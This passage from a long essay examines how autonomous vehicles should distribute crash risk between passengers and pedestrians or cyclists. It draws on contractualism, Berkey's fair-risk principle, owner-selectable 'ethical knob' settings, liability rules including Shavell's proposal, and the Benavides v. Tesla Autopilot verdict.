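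How serious this is depends on how many people never ride, which autonomous vehicles could change. Bhargava and Berkey mention that such vehicles would let people who can't drive travel by car. A blind person who now walks along a busy road might take a robotaxi instead, and so move from the right-hand column of the table to the left. People who couldn't afford the fare would stay in the right-hand column.

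The table also weakens the claim that nobody knows in advance whom a design will save, because people know whether they ride in cars even if nobody knows who will die. A defender of B could ask what residents would choose if they didn't know which group they belonged to. Someone who went by the average would choose B, with 45 deaths per million, but someone who wanted to avoid the worst position would choose A, because nobody's risk exceeds 50 under A and it could be 88 under B. Hansson makes the general point that we can't assume people in such a situation would share one rule for dealing with uncertainty. Actual consent is no better as a test, because it would let any resident veto everybody else's driving.

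### One person's complaint at a time

Contractualism, a moral theory associated with the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, does not add together different people's complaints. It holds that an act is wrong if it would be disallowed by any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer 2025) illustrates this with a case where the outcome is certain. Suppose we could kill Bob to spare ten million people some slight discomfort. Contractualists compare Bob's complaint with that of each of the ten million individually. Bob has much more to lose than any of them, so we may not kill him.

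When the outcome is uncertain, contractualists disagree about when to weigh the complaints. Johann Frick and others weigh them before the outcome is known, so a small chance of death counts as a small burden. In the city with two groups, choosing B over A adds 38 in a million to the yearly risk of someone who never rides, while choosing A over B adds only 16 in a million to a rider's. The non-rider's complaint is larger, so A wins, although five more people die each year. A also wins against C, where the corresponding figures are 60 and 20. But if C were the only alternative to human drivers, it would be permissible, because keeping human drivers would add 70 in a million to a rider's risk, while switching to C would add only 10 in a million to a non-rider's.

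James (2012), in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, describes the worry that judging complaints before the outcomes are known makes contractualism hard to distinguish from cost-benefit analysis. The worry is justified in a city where everybody travels in the same way, because the design with the fewest deaths also gives each person the best prospects. It disappears when there are two groups with opposed interests. Endörfer concentrates on such cases because he thinks many real cases are similar.

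Defenders of B can answer that this lets five people die each year over differences in risk that no individual would notice. This is a strong reply, especially because the five would have at least as much to complain about as anyone else who dies. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, describes a similar conflict in public health between saving the greater number and saving those most at risk. John thinks that judging complaints beforehand fits our intuitions in many such cases but perhaps can't fit all of them.

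Other contractualists weigh the complaints people will have once the harm has happened. Even if nobody knows who will die, they say, we know that somebody will, and that person's complaint counts in full. Endörfer's main example is Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies and who loses an arm when debris falls from a plane. Critics object that this approach would forbid air travel, and the same objection applies to cars. Endörfer replies that air travel can be justified to Jeb if he receives enough compensation, $500,000 in the example.

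He thinks the other camp can't explain why Jeb should get that money. If the chance of injury is one in a million, paying everyone under the flight path 50 cents in advance is worth as much to each of them, on average, as promising them that money if they are injured. Jeb would then get nothing more after losing his arm, which Endörfer calls callous. The same could happen under C. At the US Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life, $14.2 million, an extra 10 in a million risk of death is worth $142. A company could send that sum every year to each person who never rides and then owe nothing to the family of anyone its cars killed.

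Compensating people afterwards answers this objection when someone loses an arm, but much less well when someone dies. Judging the designs by the harm that actually results also gives little help in choosing between them, since somebody dies under A, B and C alike, and a passenger's death is as strong a complaint as a pedestrian's. Suikkanen suggests considering both the harm people actually suffer and the risk they have to live under. If the deaths balance out, the choice would presumably depend on the risk, which again favours A.

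### Who is on foot?

People who never ride in cars may already be worse off in other ways. Some can't afford a car or a taxi, and others are too young, too old or too disabled to drive. A design that protects them less would then add to these disadvantages.

The same number of collisions does more physical harm if many of the pedestrians are children or old people. Tyndall's crash data suggested that tall front ends are especially dangerous to children. Old people are more fragile, and a 70-year-old is about three times as likely as a 20-year-old to die in a crash.

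But being on foot is a rough proxy for being disadvantaged. Old and disabled people also travel as passengers, and some of them can't practically get around without a car. Poor people who drive tend to have older and cheaper cars, which usually protect them less. Deaths in these groups are in the vehicle column, where B does the most good, while the deaths of people on foot include some who were healthy and well-off.

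The choice between A and B depends heavily on whose deaths get extra weight. If we gave extra weight to every death on foot or bicycle, A would become better than B once such a death counted a third more than a death in a vehicle. Suppose instead that we gave extra weight only to the deaths of disadvantaged people, and that they made up half of those who die on foot or bicycle and a fifth of those who die in vehicles. A disadvantaged person's death would then have to count about 2.4 times as much as anyone else's before A became better. Both shares are invented, and a city would need real ones before it could use this objection to choose a design. Many people who would spend more on crossings in poor districts would also refuse to count deaths so unequally.

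### Whether a fairer design was available

Choosing A over B is not levelling down, though it may seem to let passengers die only so that nobody gets ahead. Under A, 15 people on foot or bicycle survive who would die under B. A design with 30 deaths in vehicles and 35 on foot or bicycle would be levelling down. The gap between the groups is smaller than under B, but 20 more people die and nobody gains. The equality term in the Munich planner can cause this kind of result. The levelling-down objection succeeds against people who value equal risk for its own sake, but it does not affect Kauppinen's argument about responsibility or the contractualists' argument about complaints.

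C is much harder to defend than B. It makes one group less safe than it is now, and the members of that group who never ride in the cars get little or nothing in return. Justice Everywhere's *What, if any, harm can a self-driving car do?* argues that there must be a constraint against self-driving cars doing harm, though its precise form is unsettled. Bhargava and Berkey hold that nobody may use a means that imposes a significantly higher risk on others than an equally available, effective and affordable alternative, and they would count an increase of 5 or 10 percent across a large population as significant. Deaths among pedestrians and cyclists are 10 percent higher under C than with human drivers and 26 percent higher than under B. In the invented city, B is available and kills fewer people in total, so even people who mainly want to save lives have reason to object to C, whose only advantage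 over B is that it is better for passengers. If neither A nor B existed, C's 54 fewer deaths a year would be a serious argument for allowing it.

B leaves both groups safer than before. Some of the 35 pedestrians and cyclists who die under B might not have been among the 40 whom human drivers would have killed, but nobody can know which ones, and everyone's chances improve. A complaint against B therefore has to be about what the manufacturer could have built instead. The philosopher Yunmeng Cai, whom Endörfer quotes, says people can reasonably reject a risk if "a similar benefit could be achieved with a lower level of risk".

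The clearest case is a fix that makes passengers no less safe. If better detection of pedestrians reduced B's deaths on foot from 35 to 25 and left deaths in vehicles at 10, the total would fall too, and only the price of the fix would be left to debate. A harder case is a design D with 25 deaths in vehicles and 20 on foot or bicycle. It has the same total as B, so counting deaths gives no reason to prefer either, but D is fairer. More passengers would die under D than under B, but still fewer than half as many as today. Bhargava and Berkey make this point about impartial programming in general, arguing that passengers don't need priority to be better off than they were as drivers, as long as autonomous vehicles are safer than ordinary ones.

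If no such design exists, the choice is between A and B, and there is real disagreement about which is better. Five lives a year are a lot to lose for a fairer distribution of risk. Losing them is hardest to justify in a city where nearly everyone rides, and easier to justify where many people never do.

If D takes a year longer to develop than B, waiting for it means 55 more people die, 50 in vehicles and 5 on foot or bicycle. A city could prevent those deaths by allowing B now and requiring the manufacturer to switch to D when it is ready. Such a switch is far easier with software than with truck hoods. A manufacturer that kept selling B when it had D ready, or could have had it at modest cost, would be much harder to excuse.

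## May a company give priority to the people inside?

A city choosing between designs has no reason to prefer one resident to another, but a company that sells cars or rides may think it has one, because some of those residents are its customers. They pay it and trust it with their lives, while people in other cars or on foot have made no agreement with it. The data-industry organisation TDWI (2023) points out that car buyers sign consent forms, but nobody asks bystanders to sign one. A company could conclude from this difference that it owes bystanders less, or that they, unlike its customers, have given it no permission to endanger them.

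### What customers can ask for

Few people think a mother must value a stranger's life as highly as her child's. If she may protect her family, she may presumably pay someone to help her, and carmakers have sold protection for decades. The philosopher Brian Berkey, in *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic*, accepts that a firm usually does something good when it makes a product safer for its customers. Making a ladder safer endangers nobody else, but making a vehicle safer for its occupants can endanger other road users, as happened when hoods got taller.

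A bodyguard may push a client out of the way of a bullet, but may not pull a passer-by in front of the client. The fee obliges the guard to make an effort and take risks, but it doesn't give the guard or the client any right over the passer-by. Similarly, a carmaker can fit better airbags or prevent more collisions without making anyone outside the car less safe, and its customers can fairly demand this. The carmaker needs a further argument to justify having the car pass close to a cyclist to protect its passengers.

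Von Hugo of Mercedes-Benz argued that a car's passengers can be saved with more certainty than people outside it. This doesn't justify giving passengers extra weight, because an impartial planner already accounts for that difference in certainty, and the extra weight would count it twice.

Sometimes an autonomous vehicle has no passengers to protect. *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (2023) quotes the developer Nuro as saying that, if a collision is unavoidable, a vehicle without passengers can put other road users and occupied vehicles ahead of its own contents. In about half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study, the Waymo car was empty. A robotaxi company could adopt Nuro's policy for all its empty trips and risk only damage to its cars.

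### From one driver to a whole fleet

In another version of Kauppinen's case of the sunbather and the ravine, the car has a human driver, Sherry. He presumes that she should go into the ravine because she chose to drive. But many philosophers hold that people may give their own lives some priority, and he leaves open whether Sherry may let the car continue towards the sunbather. She must not steer towards somebody to save herself.

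Kauppinen then imagines that a bystander with a remote control can direct the car either way. The bystander's own life is not at stake, so they must choose the ravine. He puts the programmer of an autonomous vehicle in the bystander's position.

A company could object that its programmers are not bystanders, because they work for a firm that has a contract with the owner. Kauppinen stipulates that his programmer has no special obligation to anyone in the case, though he allows that such obligations can matter, for instance when the person at risk is your own child. But selling someone a car doesn't create an obligation comparable to a parent's. If Sherry has no right to steer towards the sunbather, she can't gain one by paying a company to do it for her.

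The claim that she is permitted to let the car run on is harder to dismiss. If she is, it is because she would otherwise be required to give up her life. A customer choosing a car gives up far less. In the earlier overtaking example, the wider pass raised a passenger's risk of death by about 1 in 27,000 a year. The special reason for favouring the passenger therefore doesn't apply, and the passenger's and cyclists' risks should be compared on equal terms. This doesn't prove that the company must choose the wider pass, because each cyclist's risk is small too.

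A similar gap appears in criminal law. The defence of necessity can excuse someone who harms another person to escape a serious danger. Generally, the danger must be present, the person must not have created it or have had another way to avoid it, and the response must be proportionate. Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (*The Ethical Knob*, 2017) think a driver who stays on course to save their own life could use this defence even if several pedestrians die. But a programmer is in no danger, and legal systems disagree about whether the defence covers people who harm one person to rescue another.

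A programmer also cannot claim to have merely let something happen. A driver who fails to swerve has arguably done nothing, but a programmer decides in advance when the car will swerve and when it won't. Contissa and colleagues conclude that no jurisdiction would accept a program that kills several pedestrians to save one passenger. They cite no cases to support this sweeping claim, and it concerns deaths that are certain, whereas a car's planning software mostly deals with small differences in probability.

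### Berkey's principle of fair risk distribution

Berkey's chapter is about the period when autonomous and human-driven vehicles share the road. He proposes that companies program their vehicles to distribute road risks as equally as possible among everyone motor vehicles might harm, unless there is a morally compelling reason not to.

Reducing total harm is one such reason, even when some people's prospects get worse as a result. A policy brief based on the chapter, *How Should Autonomous Vehicles Redistribute the Risks of the Road?* (Berkey, 2019), includes this condition in the principle itself. The principle is therefore less egalitarian than its name suggests. In the invented city, it would favour design B, with 45 deaths, over the more equal design A, with 50. It would also favour D over B, because D spreads the same number of deaths more evenly.

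He expects few conflicts between equality and low total harm. People don't know which side of a future collision they will be on, so software that minimises total harm tends to give them all similar prospects. He mentions an exception for someone who always travels a dangerous road in the same direction. People who never ride in cars are a much larger exception, since they will always be outside the car.

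Where pedestrians and cyclists are involved, Berkey finds it plausible that people in vehicles should carry more of the risk. They impose serious risks on others for their own benefit, whereas a pedestrian endangers nobody just by using the road and a cyclist endangers others only slightly. On this view, it might be wrong for a car to swerve into one pedestrian even if that were the only way to save several passengers. The philosopher Patrick Lin similarly suggests in Stanford CIS's *Automated cars and AI* that whoever introduces a new risk to society should bear most of it.

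This part of Berkey's view needs more work, as he admits. Sparing the pedestrian by harming several passengers increases total harm, and elsewhere he puts reducing total harm ahead of equality. He doesn't say how many passengers it would take to change the answer. His principle gives clear guidance about people in other cars but only a tentative suggestion about pedestrians.

Berkey's main worry about other cars is that any priority for an autonomous vehicle's passengers would move risk from richer people to poorer ones, because he expects these vehicles to be luxuries at first. In his illustration, passenger-first vehicles have 70 percent fewer accidents than human-driven ones, but when the two kinds collide, people in the human-driven vehicle die five times as often and suffer serious injuries three times as often. The average person in the autonomous vehicle has a six-figure income, while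 the average person in the human-driven one has a below-average income. Berkey thinks this would be unacceptable if companies could have spread the risk more evenly without causing more deaths.

If autonomous vehicles cost no more than ordinary ones, Berkey would accept giving their passengers some priority over people who still chose to drive, because those drivers would be putting everyone in avoidable danger. His objection to favouring passengers over other motorists would therefore weaken as prices fell, but his reason for protecting pedestrians doesn't depend on prices. Robotaxis already let people ride without buying a car, though Berkey predicts that paying for every trip would cost more for a time than running an ordinary car.

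### Cliffside Road

In Berkey's main case, a human-driven bus on a narrow cliff road swerves from the lane beside the drop into the oncoming lane to avoid an animal. An autonomous car with one occupant then comes round a sharp bend towards the bus. If the car stays in its lane, the bus driver will almost certainly swerve back, with a 90 percent chance of losing control and going over the cliff, which would kill the driver and all 30 passengers. If the car instead drives into the rock wall on its own side, the bus has a 99 percent chance of continuing safely, but the car's occupant has a 10 percent chance of dying and, if they survive, a 50 percent chance of serious injury.

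Staying in the lane means 31 × 0.9 = 27.9 expected deaths, while hitting the wall means 0.1 in the car. Even if everyone on the bus died in the remaining 1 percent of cases, that would add only 0.31, for a total of 0.41. The occupant also has a 45 percent chance of surviving with a serious injury.

Berkey is clearly right about this case, but the case is so lopsided that it rules out only an extreme priority for passengers. Counting deaths alone, a planner would stay in the lane only if it gave its passenger's life about 276 times the weight of each life on the bus. If it counted a serious injury as equal to a death, as the Munich planner does, the ratio would still have to be about 50. The profit-maximising firm in the earlier model valued a passenger only 6.5 times as highly as a third party, so it would choose the wall.

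Moderate priority changes the decision when fewer people are at risk. Suppose a car with only a driver replaces the bus, and the other probabilities stay the same. Staying in the lane results in 0.9 expected deaths, while hitting the wall results in 0.11 expected deaths and 0.45 expected serious injuries. If a serious injury counts as much as a death, an impartial planner compares 0.9 with 0.56 and chooses the wall. The firm's planner divides the other driver's harm by 6.5 and stays in the lane.

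The software also has to assess the situation accurately. *Enter Technico* (Hölzer, 2025), a review of work on moral dilemmas in autonomous driving, notes that current systems can't always detect how many people are involved. In Cliffside Road, an impartial car wouldn't need an exact count, because the wall is the better choice even if the bus carries only its driver. But it would need a good estimate of how a frightened bus driver will steer.

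Berkey's second case, Country Road, shows how a vehicle that puts its passengers first could avoid a crash by causing one between other vehicles. A small car with two people in it has stopped across the lane of an autonomous SUV. The SUV can hit the car, which would almost certainly kill the car's passenger. It can drive into a concrete wall, with a 2 percent chance of death and a 30 percent chance of serious injury for its own occupant. Or it can cross the oncoming lane in front of a truck, which risks only a minor injury to its occupant. But the truck driver then has a 70 percent chance of swerving into the stopped car, which would have a 90 percent chance of killing both people inside. Crossing the lane therefore causes 1.26 expected deaths, more than hitting the car would. The SUV would probably drive away undamaged, and a safety comparison that counts only vehicles that make contact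 would omit the SUV.

### May other companies follow?

Carmakers could answer Berkey that if they may sell large SUVs, which protect their occupants and endanger people in smaller cars, they may also sell software that does the same. Berkey replies that selling such SUVs is morally troubling too. He thinks nobody should be able to buy safety on the road that puts others in more danger, and he compares this with the common belief that access to medical care should not depend on wealth.

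He also suggests why few people object to SUV makers. If one maker stopped selling SUVs, its customers would buy from another and the roads would be no safer. A company that would be the first to sell a dangerous kind of vehicle seems to have a stronger reason not to.

Berkey applies the same distinction to software. He argues that no company may be the first to sell vehicles that systematically favour their occupants. Once one company has done so, he thinks it is probably permissible for others to follow, because customers would desert any company that refused and its refusal would protect nobody. He calls the first sale "a very serious moral violation", but doesn't expect many companies to resist the temptation.

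This excuses followers too easily, at least if only some customers would leave. Suppose passenger-first software in one company's fleet would kill ten more people a year than impartial software. If the company refuses to use it and 70 percent of its customers move to a passenger-first rival, the refusal still prevents three of those deaths. It would prevent none only if every customer left. The earlier surveys give little reason to expect that, since more than half of Sui's Chinese participants were reluctant to buy a car that put its owner's safety first.

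A company that follows its competitors in favoring passengers still endangers people who have not agreed to it, even if it would otherwise lose every customer. Berkey's permission makes sense if what matters is how risk is distributed among road users overall. It makes less sense if each company also has its own duty not to harm people, as Kauppinen's argument implies, because that duty would apply even if another company would have caused the same harm.

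Priority for passengers comes in degrees that outsiders can't easily see, so a company could claim to match a rival while going slightly further, and the next company could then match that. To prevent this, Berkey's rule would have to let companies match only what a competitor demonstrably does.

Followers also have options besides joining in or losing their customers. They can publish how their software weighs risks, and they can support a law that binds their competitors too. Berkey would prefer a legal requirement to relying on each company's conscience. Competition is a weak excuse for favouring passengers if the company using it lobbies against any such law.

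### Would passenger-first cars save more lives by selling sooner?

The most serious defence of passenger-first design is that it might save lives by bringing autonomous vehicles into use sooner. Bonnefon and colleagues warned that cars programmed to sacrifice their passengers might put buyers off. The law firm Alston & Bird (2017) concluded from this that regulations requiring every autonomous vehicle to minimise total harm could increase harm by delaying the technology.

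Suppose passenger-first cars cut deaths per mile by 60 percent compared with human drivers, and impartial cars cut them by 70 percent. If each mile replaces a human-driven one, passenger-first cars save more lives only if they drive more than about 17 percent further (0.70 / 0.60 ≈ 1.167). For example, if human drivers kill 10 people per billion miles, impartial cars that drive 100 billion miles save 700 lives, and passenger-first cars would need to drive almost 117 billion miles to save as many.

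Passenger-first cars can also save more lives in total if they are introduced earlier. In a hypothetical region, human drivers kill 100 people a year. Passenger-first cars could take over all the driving today and save 60 people a year, while impartial cars could save 70 but would take over a year later. The impartial cars would need six years to make up for that delay and sixty years to make up for a ten-year delay, so long delays matter to anyone who cares about total deaths.

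The required difference in mileage could be even smaller than 17 percent. In Geisslinger's simulations, the selfish planner reduced total harm by 46 percent compared with the standard planner, and the ethical one reduced it by 47 percent, so selfish cars would need only 2 or 3 percent more miles to prevent as much harm. But harm to vulnerable road users fell by 56 percent with the selfish planner and 81 percent with the ethical one, so selfish cars would have to drive over 40 percent further to prevent as much harm to them. Selfish cars might therefore sell well enough to save more people overall while still saving fewer pedestrians and cyclists. The simulations used another planner as the baseline, not human drivers, so these figures only illustrate how this could happen.

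Berkey agrees that passenger-first cars would be better than today's roads if companies had to choose between the two, but he doubts that they do. He thinks buyers who understood how much safer an impartial autonomous car was than their present car should be willing to use it, so companies ought to explain this before giving in to buyers' preference for priority. In Geisslinger's simulations, the people in the car suffered only about 6 percent more harm with the ethical planner than with the selfish one.

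There is little direct evidence on adoption. If sales followed the answers in the 2015 surveys, passenger-first cars would easily outsell others, but participants were judging a certain sacrifice rather than a small difference in risk. Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles between the end of March and the end of June 2026, although the company doesn't advertise a passenger-first rule. People will evidently ride without that promise, though some may assume that the car would protect them first. Taking a taxi is also a much smaller commitment than buying a car.

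Companies and governments can increase adoption in other ways, such as by lowering fares. Bhargava and Berkey argue that the main reasons for compulsory vaccination would also support compulsory use of autonomous vehicles once certain conditions hold. Anyone who defends passenger-first cars as the fastest way to save lives has to show that such alternatives would be slower or worse.

A company might propose to sell passenger-first cars now and make them impartial with a software update once they are common. This would capture the early benefit, but customers who had paid for priority could reasonably feel cheated.

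### Letting owners choose

Some writers would let passengers, rather than companies, make the choice. The philosopher Jason Millar argued for this in 2014 in Robohub's *An ethical dilemma*, which asked who should pick the victim when a crash is unavoidable, and in an article for Quartz. He uses the tunnel case, in which the car must hit a child or kill its occupant. He argues that this is an end-of-life decision for the occupant, and that medical ethics generally leaves such decisions to the patient, just as a person with cancer decides whether to have chemotherapy. He accuses engineers who settle the tunnel case for everybody of "paternalism by design".

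The comparison supports the proposal only where an owner chooses to die in place of the child. Patients decide what happens to their own bodies, but they can't choose to have someone else die instead of them.

Contissa and colleagues designed a control for this purpose, the "ethical knob". Its simplest version has an altruistic setting that favours third parties, an impartial one, and an egoistic one that favours passengers. A finer version gives the passenger's life a weight of x and a third party's life a weight of 1 − x. The car multiplies each weight by that person's probability of death and picks the path with the lower result.

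In their example, the owner chooses x = 0.6 and so values their own life 1.5 times as highly as a stranger's. Swerving has a 50 percent chance of killing the passenger, and staying on course has a 90 percent chance of killing a pedestrian. The score is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 for swerving and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for staying on course, so the car swerves, because it chooses the lower score. If the pedestrian's chance of dying falls to 70 percent, the score for staying on course drops to 0.28 and the car no longer swerves, although an impartial car still would.

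At a more extreme setting, an owner might value their own life 99 times as highly as a stranger's. Their car would then be certain to hit a pedestrian rather than swerve and take a 2 percent risk of killing its passenger, even though swerving would kill nobody in 98 out of 100 such cases. Contissa and colleagues accept that the law would have to limit how selfish a setting can be. They would hold both the manufacturer and the user liable if the knob allowed an illegal choice, and they expect insurers to charge more for egoistic settings.

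They see a legal advantage in the knob. An owner's own life is at stake, so the defence of necessity might protect an owner where it would not protect a programmer. But the owner sets the knob in advance, when there is no present danger to escape. *Here's a Terrible Idea* (Lin, 2014) reports a survey in which 44 percent of respondents wanted a personal setting and only 12 percent wanted the manufacturer to decide. Lin still thinks the idea is bad for customers as well as strangers. The setting passes responsibility from the company to the owner, and Lin warns that an injury the owner foresaw when choosing it may count as premeditated.

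Companies might welcome that transfer, since they could sell aggressive driving while their customers were liable for the collisions. At a conference reported by Fortune (2019), Omoju Miller, a machine learning engineer at GitHub, proposed that owners pick a "morality mode". Someone who liked to speed and cut off other drivers could choose an aggressive setting and would be liable for any resulting collision.

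Letting passengers choose a car's ethics setting gives the choice to the people who gain most from a selfish one. Bracanović, in *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, cites a poll in which 64 percent of participants said they would sacrifice a child to save themselves. He also discusses an argument by Gogoll and Müller that individual choice creates a prisoner's dilemma, in which each passenger does better by choosing a selfish setting but everyone ends up worse off.

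| A rider's chance of dying in a year, per million | Everyone else impartial | Everyone else egoistic |
|---|---|---|
| Own car impartial | 30 | 45 |
| Own car egoistic | 25 | 40 |

An egoistic setting lowers the rider's own risk by 5 in a million, whatever the others choose. If everyone chooses it, each rider's risk is 40 in a million instead of 30. Even people who would prefer to be impartial may switch once they realise that others are taking advantage of them. Pedestrians are worse off than anyone in the table because they have no setting to change in response.

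Bracanović rejects both personal and compulsory settings and would give cars no rules for choosing one life over another. That might work for rare dilemmas, but a car must keep some distance from cyclists, and any distance divides risk between them and its passengers. *Autonomous Vehicles and Ethical Settings* argues for a hybrid in which regulation would at least set the defaults.

Kauppinen would allow owners a narrower choice. They could choose settings that sacrifice themselves for others, but not settings that guarantee their own survival at others' expense, so the knob could turn only from impartial towards altruistic. Even this choice is suitable only for an owner who rides alone, because an altruistic setting could also sacrifice a child in the back seat.

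## Does liability make manufacturers pay for harm to people outside the car?

A company that has to pay for every cyclist its cars kill has a reason to protect cyclists, even if its customers don't care about them. In the earlier model, the weight the firm gives a third party's death relative to a passenger's is Lt / (V + Lp), where V is what buyers pay to avoid one passenger death, and Lt and Lp are what the firm expects to pay when a third party or a passenger dies. If V is $13 million and Lp is zero, the firm weighs the two deaths equally once Lt reaches $13 million. How close Lt gets to that depends on the legal rule and on how many victims' families collect under it.

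### What the family has to prove

Under a negligence rule, a company pays if it failed to take reasonable care. Under product-defect law, it pays if a defect in the car caused the harm. Under strict liability, it pays whenever its car caused the harm. The table applies each rule to a death for which a court would set damages at $10 million.

| Rule | What the family must prove | Payment if the victim was careful | Payment if the victim was 40 percent at fault |
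|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Careless conduct that caused the death | $10 million | $6 million |
| Product defect | A defect that caused the death | $10 million | $6 million |
| Strict liability | That the car caused the death | $10 million | $6 million, or $10 million if the law allows no deduction |

In the United States, a product liability claim about a car's design usually works much like a negligence claim, although lawyers often call product liability "strict". *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed in support of Tesla, describes the two tests that Florida courts use. Under the first, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. This test suits bystanders poorly, because a car's buyers may well expect it to protect them first. Under the second, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative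 would have reduced the danger and leaving it out made the product unreasonably unsafe.

In the earlier overtaking example, the wider pass is an obvious alternative design, but a family would have to discover that passing distance mattered and then show that the close pass caused their relative's death. Passing close kills three cyclists a year and passing wide kills one, so each of the three families can argue that the wider pass would have had a two-in-three chance of saving their relative. American civil courts generally ask what is more likely than not, so the families could win. If passing close raised deaths only from two to three, the chance would be one in three, and all three families might lose unless data from the crash itself helped them. A company could therefore nearly double the risk to cyclists without paying damages, as long as the only proof was statistical.

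Careless victims receive reduced damages, so a company that minimises its liability has a reason to value pedestrians differently depending on where they cross. With damages of $10 million, the firm in the model gives a careful pedestrian a weight of 10/13, or about 0.77. In California, a pedestrian who is 60 percent at fault can still recover 40 percent of the damages, which reduces the weight to 0.31. In Texas, anyone more than half responsible recovers nothing, so the same pedestrian's weight is zero. A car can seldom judge fault in the moment, but engineers know in advance that people who cross away from crossings will often get part of the blame. In *Crashing into the Unknown*, Gurney (2016) expects society to want cars to minimise harm in unavoidable crashes, whoever is at fault, but fault-based deductions push a profit-maximising company away from that policy.

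### Shavell's payments to the state

In *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles*, the legal economist Steven Shavell (2019) argues that judges don't know enough to set sensible standards for many decisions that affect safety, such as whether sensors should detect black ice. He sees strict liability as a solution, because a company that pays for every accident will weigh these decisions itself, including ones that no court has heard of. How much room a car should leave a cyclist is one such decision.

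But Shavell also argues that ordinary strict liability would not improve safety once all vehicles are autonomous. He assumes that every accident involves exactly two vehicles and does the same harm to each, $25,000 in his example. He also assumes that carmakers compete, buyers know how safe each car is, and nobody is risk-averse. Suppose that spending $1,000 more on a car would prevent 0.025 accidents. This would avoid $1,250 of harm in total, more than the extra cost. But the buyer would avoid only $625 of harm to themselves, so without liability they would refuse to pay the extra $1,000.

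Making each manufacturer compensate the people in the other car doesn't change which car the buyer chooses. The manufacturer passes the cost on to the buyer, and Shavell expects it to do so through a fee per mile. The safer car reduces those fees by $625, but the buyer no longer gains from avoiding their own injuries, because the other manufacturer would pay for them. Shavell proposes that manufacturers pay the damages to the state instead.

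| Rule | Cost of harm to the car's own passengers | Cost of harm to people in the other car | Total per accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $25,000 | $0 | $25,000 |
| Manufacturer pays the other side | $0 | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Manufacturer pays the state | $25,000 | $25,000 | $50,000 |

The table shows the combined losses of the buyer and manufacturer. These totals are the same under no liability and under payment to the other side, so Shavell treats the two rules as equivalent. In his model, a safer car protects both sides equally. He doesn't consider designs that protect one side at the other's expense, and for those designs the two rules have opposite effects. With no liability, the manufacturer ignores people in the other car. If it must compensate them in full, and its own passengers can count on full compensation from the other manufacturer, it has reason to protect only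 the people in the other car. In practice, no payment makes up for a passenger's death, so buyers would still pay something for their own safety. Shavell designed payments to the state to produce the right amount of safety, but they would also remove the incentive to shift risk, because the manufacturer would give both sides equal weight.

A negligence rule would also produce the right safety level in his model if courts knew what that level was. A manufacturer that saved the $1,000 would be liable for harm to the other side, and the cheaper car would cost its buyer more overall. But a company that met the standard would pay nothing for the accidents that still happened, so people would travel too much. The extra miles that robotaxis drive empty would likewise add to other people's risk without adding to the company's liability.

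Pedestrians don't fit the two-car model, because they suffer nearly all the harm when a car hits them. Shavell thinks ordinary strict liability, with a defence for the company if the victim was careless, may work tolerably well in such cases. In theory, pedestrians would then take proper care and the company would pay for all the remaining harm. This assumes pedestrians respond to the prospect of losing compensation, which a small child won't do. The payment would also have to match V for the company to treat pedestrians and passengers alike.

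If damages went to the state, victims would have to rely on their own insurance. Shavell considers this a cheaper way to compensate them than lawsuits, but it would poorly compensate an injured cyclist without good health or disability cover. Both parties to an accident would also save money by hiding it. He expects electronic records to prevent this, although Cruise's incomplete report about the woman its robotaxi dragged suggests that companies can't always be trusted to hand them over.

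A less radical proposal, summarised in Bloomberg Law's *Driverless Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents*, would make manufacturers responsible for accidents under a new regime comparable to workers' compensation, which pays injured employees regardless of fault. More victims would receive compensation, but workers' compensation generally pays less than a successful lawsuit, and if the new regime did the same, Lt might not rise much.

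### Benavides v. Tesla

The best-known award to a bystander in a driving-software case involved a driver-assistance system. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and reached for it. According to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), he went through an intersection at about 62 mph. The car hit an SUV parked off the road, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

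The plaintiffs argued that Autopilot was defective because it worked on a road it was not suited to, checked the driver's attention only through his hands on the wheel, and limited emergency braking to obstacles in the car's lane. They also said that Tesla had failed to warn drivers adequately. In a motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) argued that no car on the market in 2019 could have prevented the crash. It blamed McGee alone, because he had overridden the cruise control by keeping his foot on the accelerator.

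In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. The jury set the parents' damages for their daughter's death at $59 million, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025), and Angulo's damages at $70 million, according to Tesla's motion.

| | Jury's figure | Tesla's part |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides's death | $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Angulo's injuries | $70 million | $23.1 million |
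| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |
| Total | $329 million | About $243 million |

Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla refused the plaintiffs' offer to settle for $60 million, far less than the verdict. In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom let the verdict stand, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it.

Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, where the case was pending in July 2026. The punitive damages are the most vulnerable part of the judgment. Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which supports Tesla, argues that Florida courts have "all but eliminated" punitive damages in car-defect cases. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the whole judgment or, failing that, to limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot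 crash verdict*). That limit would reduce the punitive damages from $200 million to about $128 million. Tesla argues that the Constitution allows no more than the amount of the compensatory damages, about $43 million.

The verdict is poor evidence that Tesla designed its car to put passengers first. Driving through an intersection at 62 mph endangered McGee too, and much of the case concerned how Tesla supervised drivers and described its product. Tesla's decision not to have emergency braking respond to hazards outside the lane is more relevant. The Chamber of Commerce defends that decision by arguing that such braking would cause more false alarms and might lead to rear-end crashes. Uber faced the same trade-off before the Tempe crash. Both companies restricted the braking, which left more of the risk with people outside the car.

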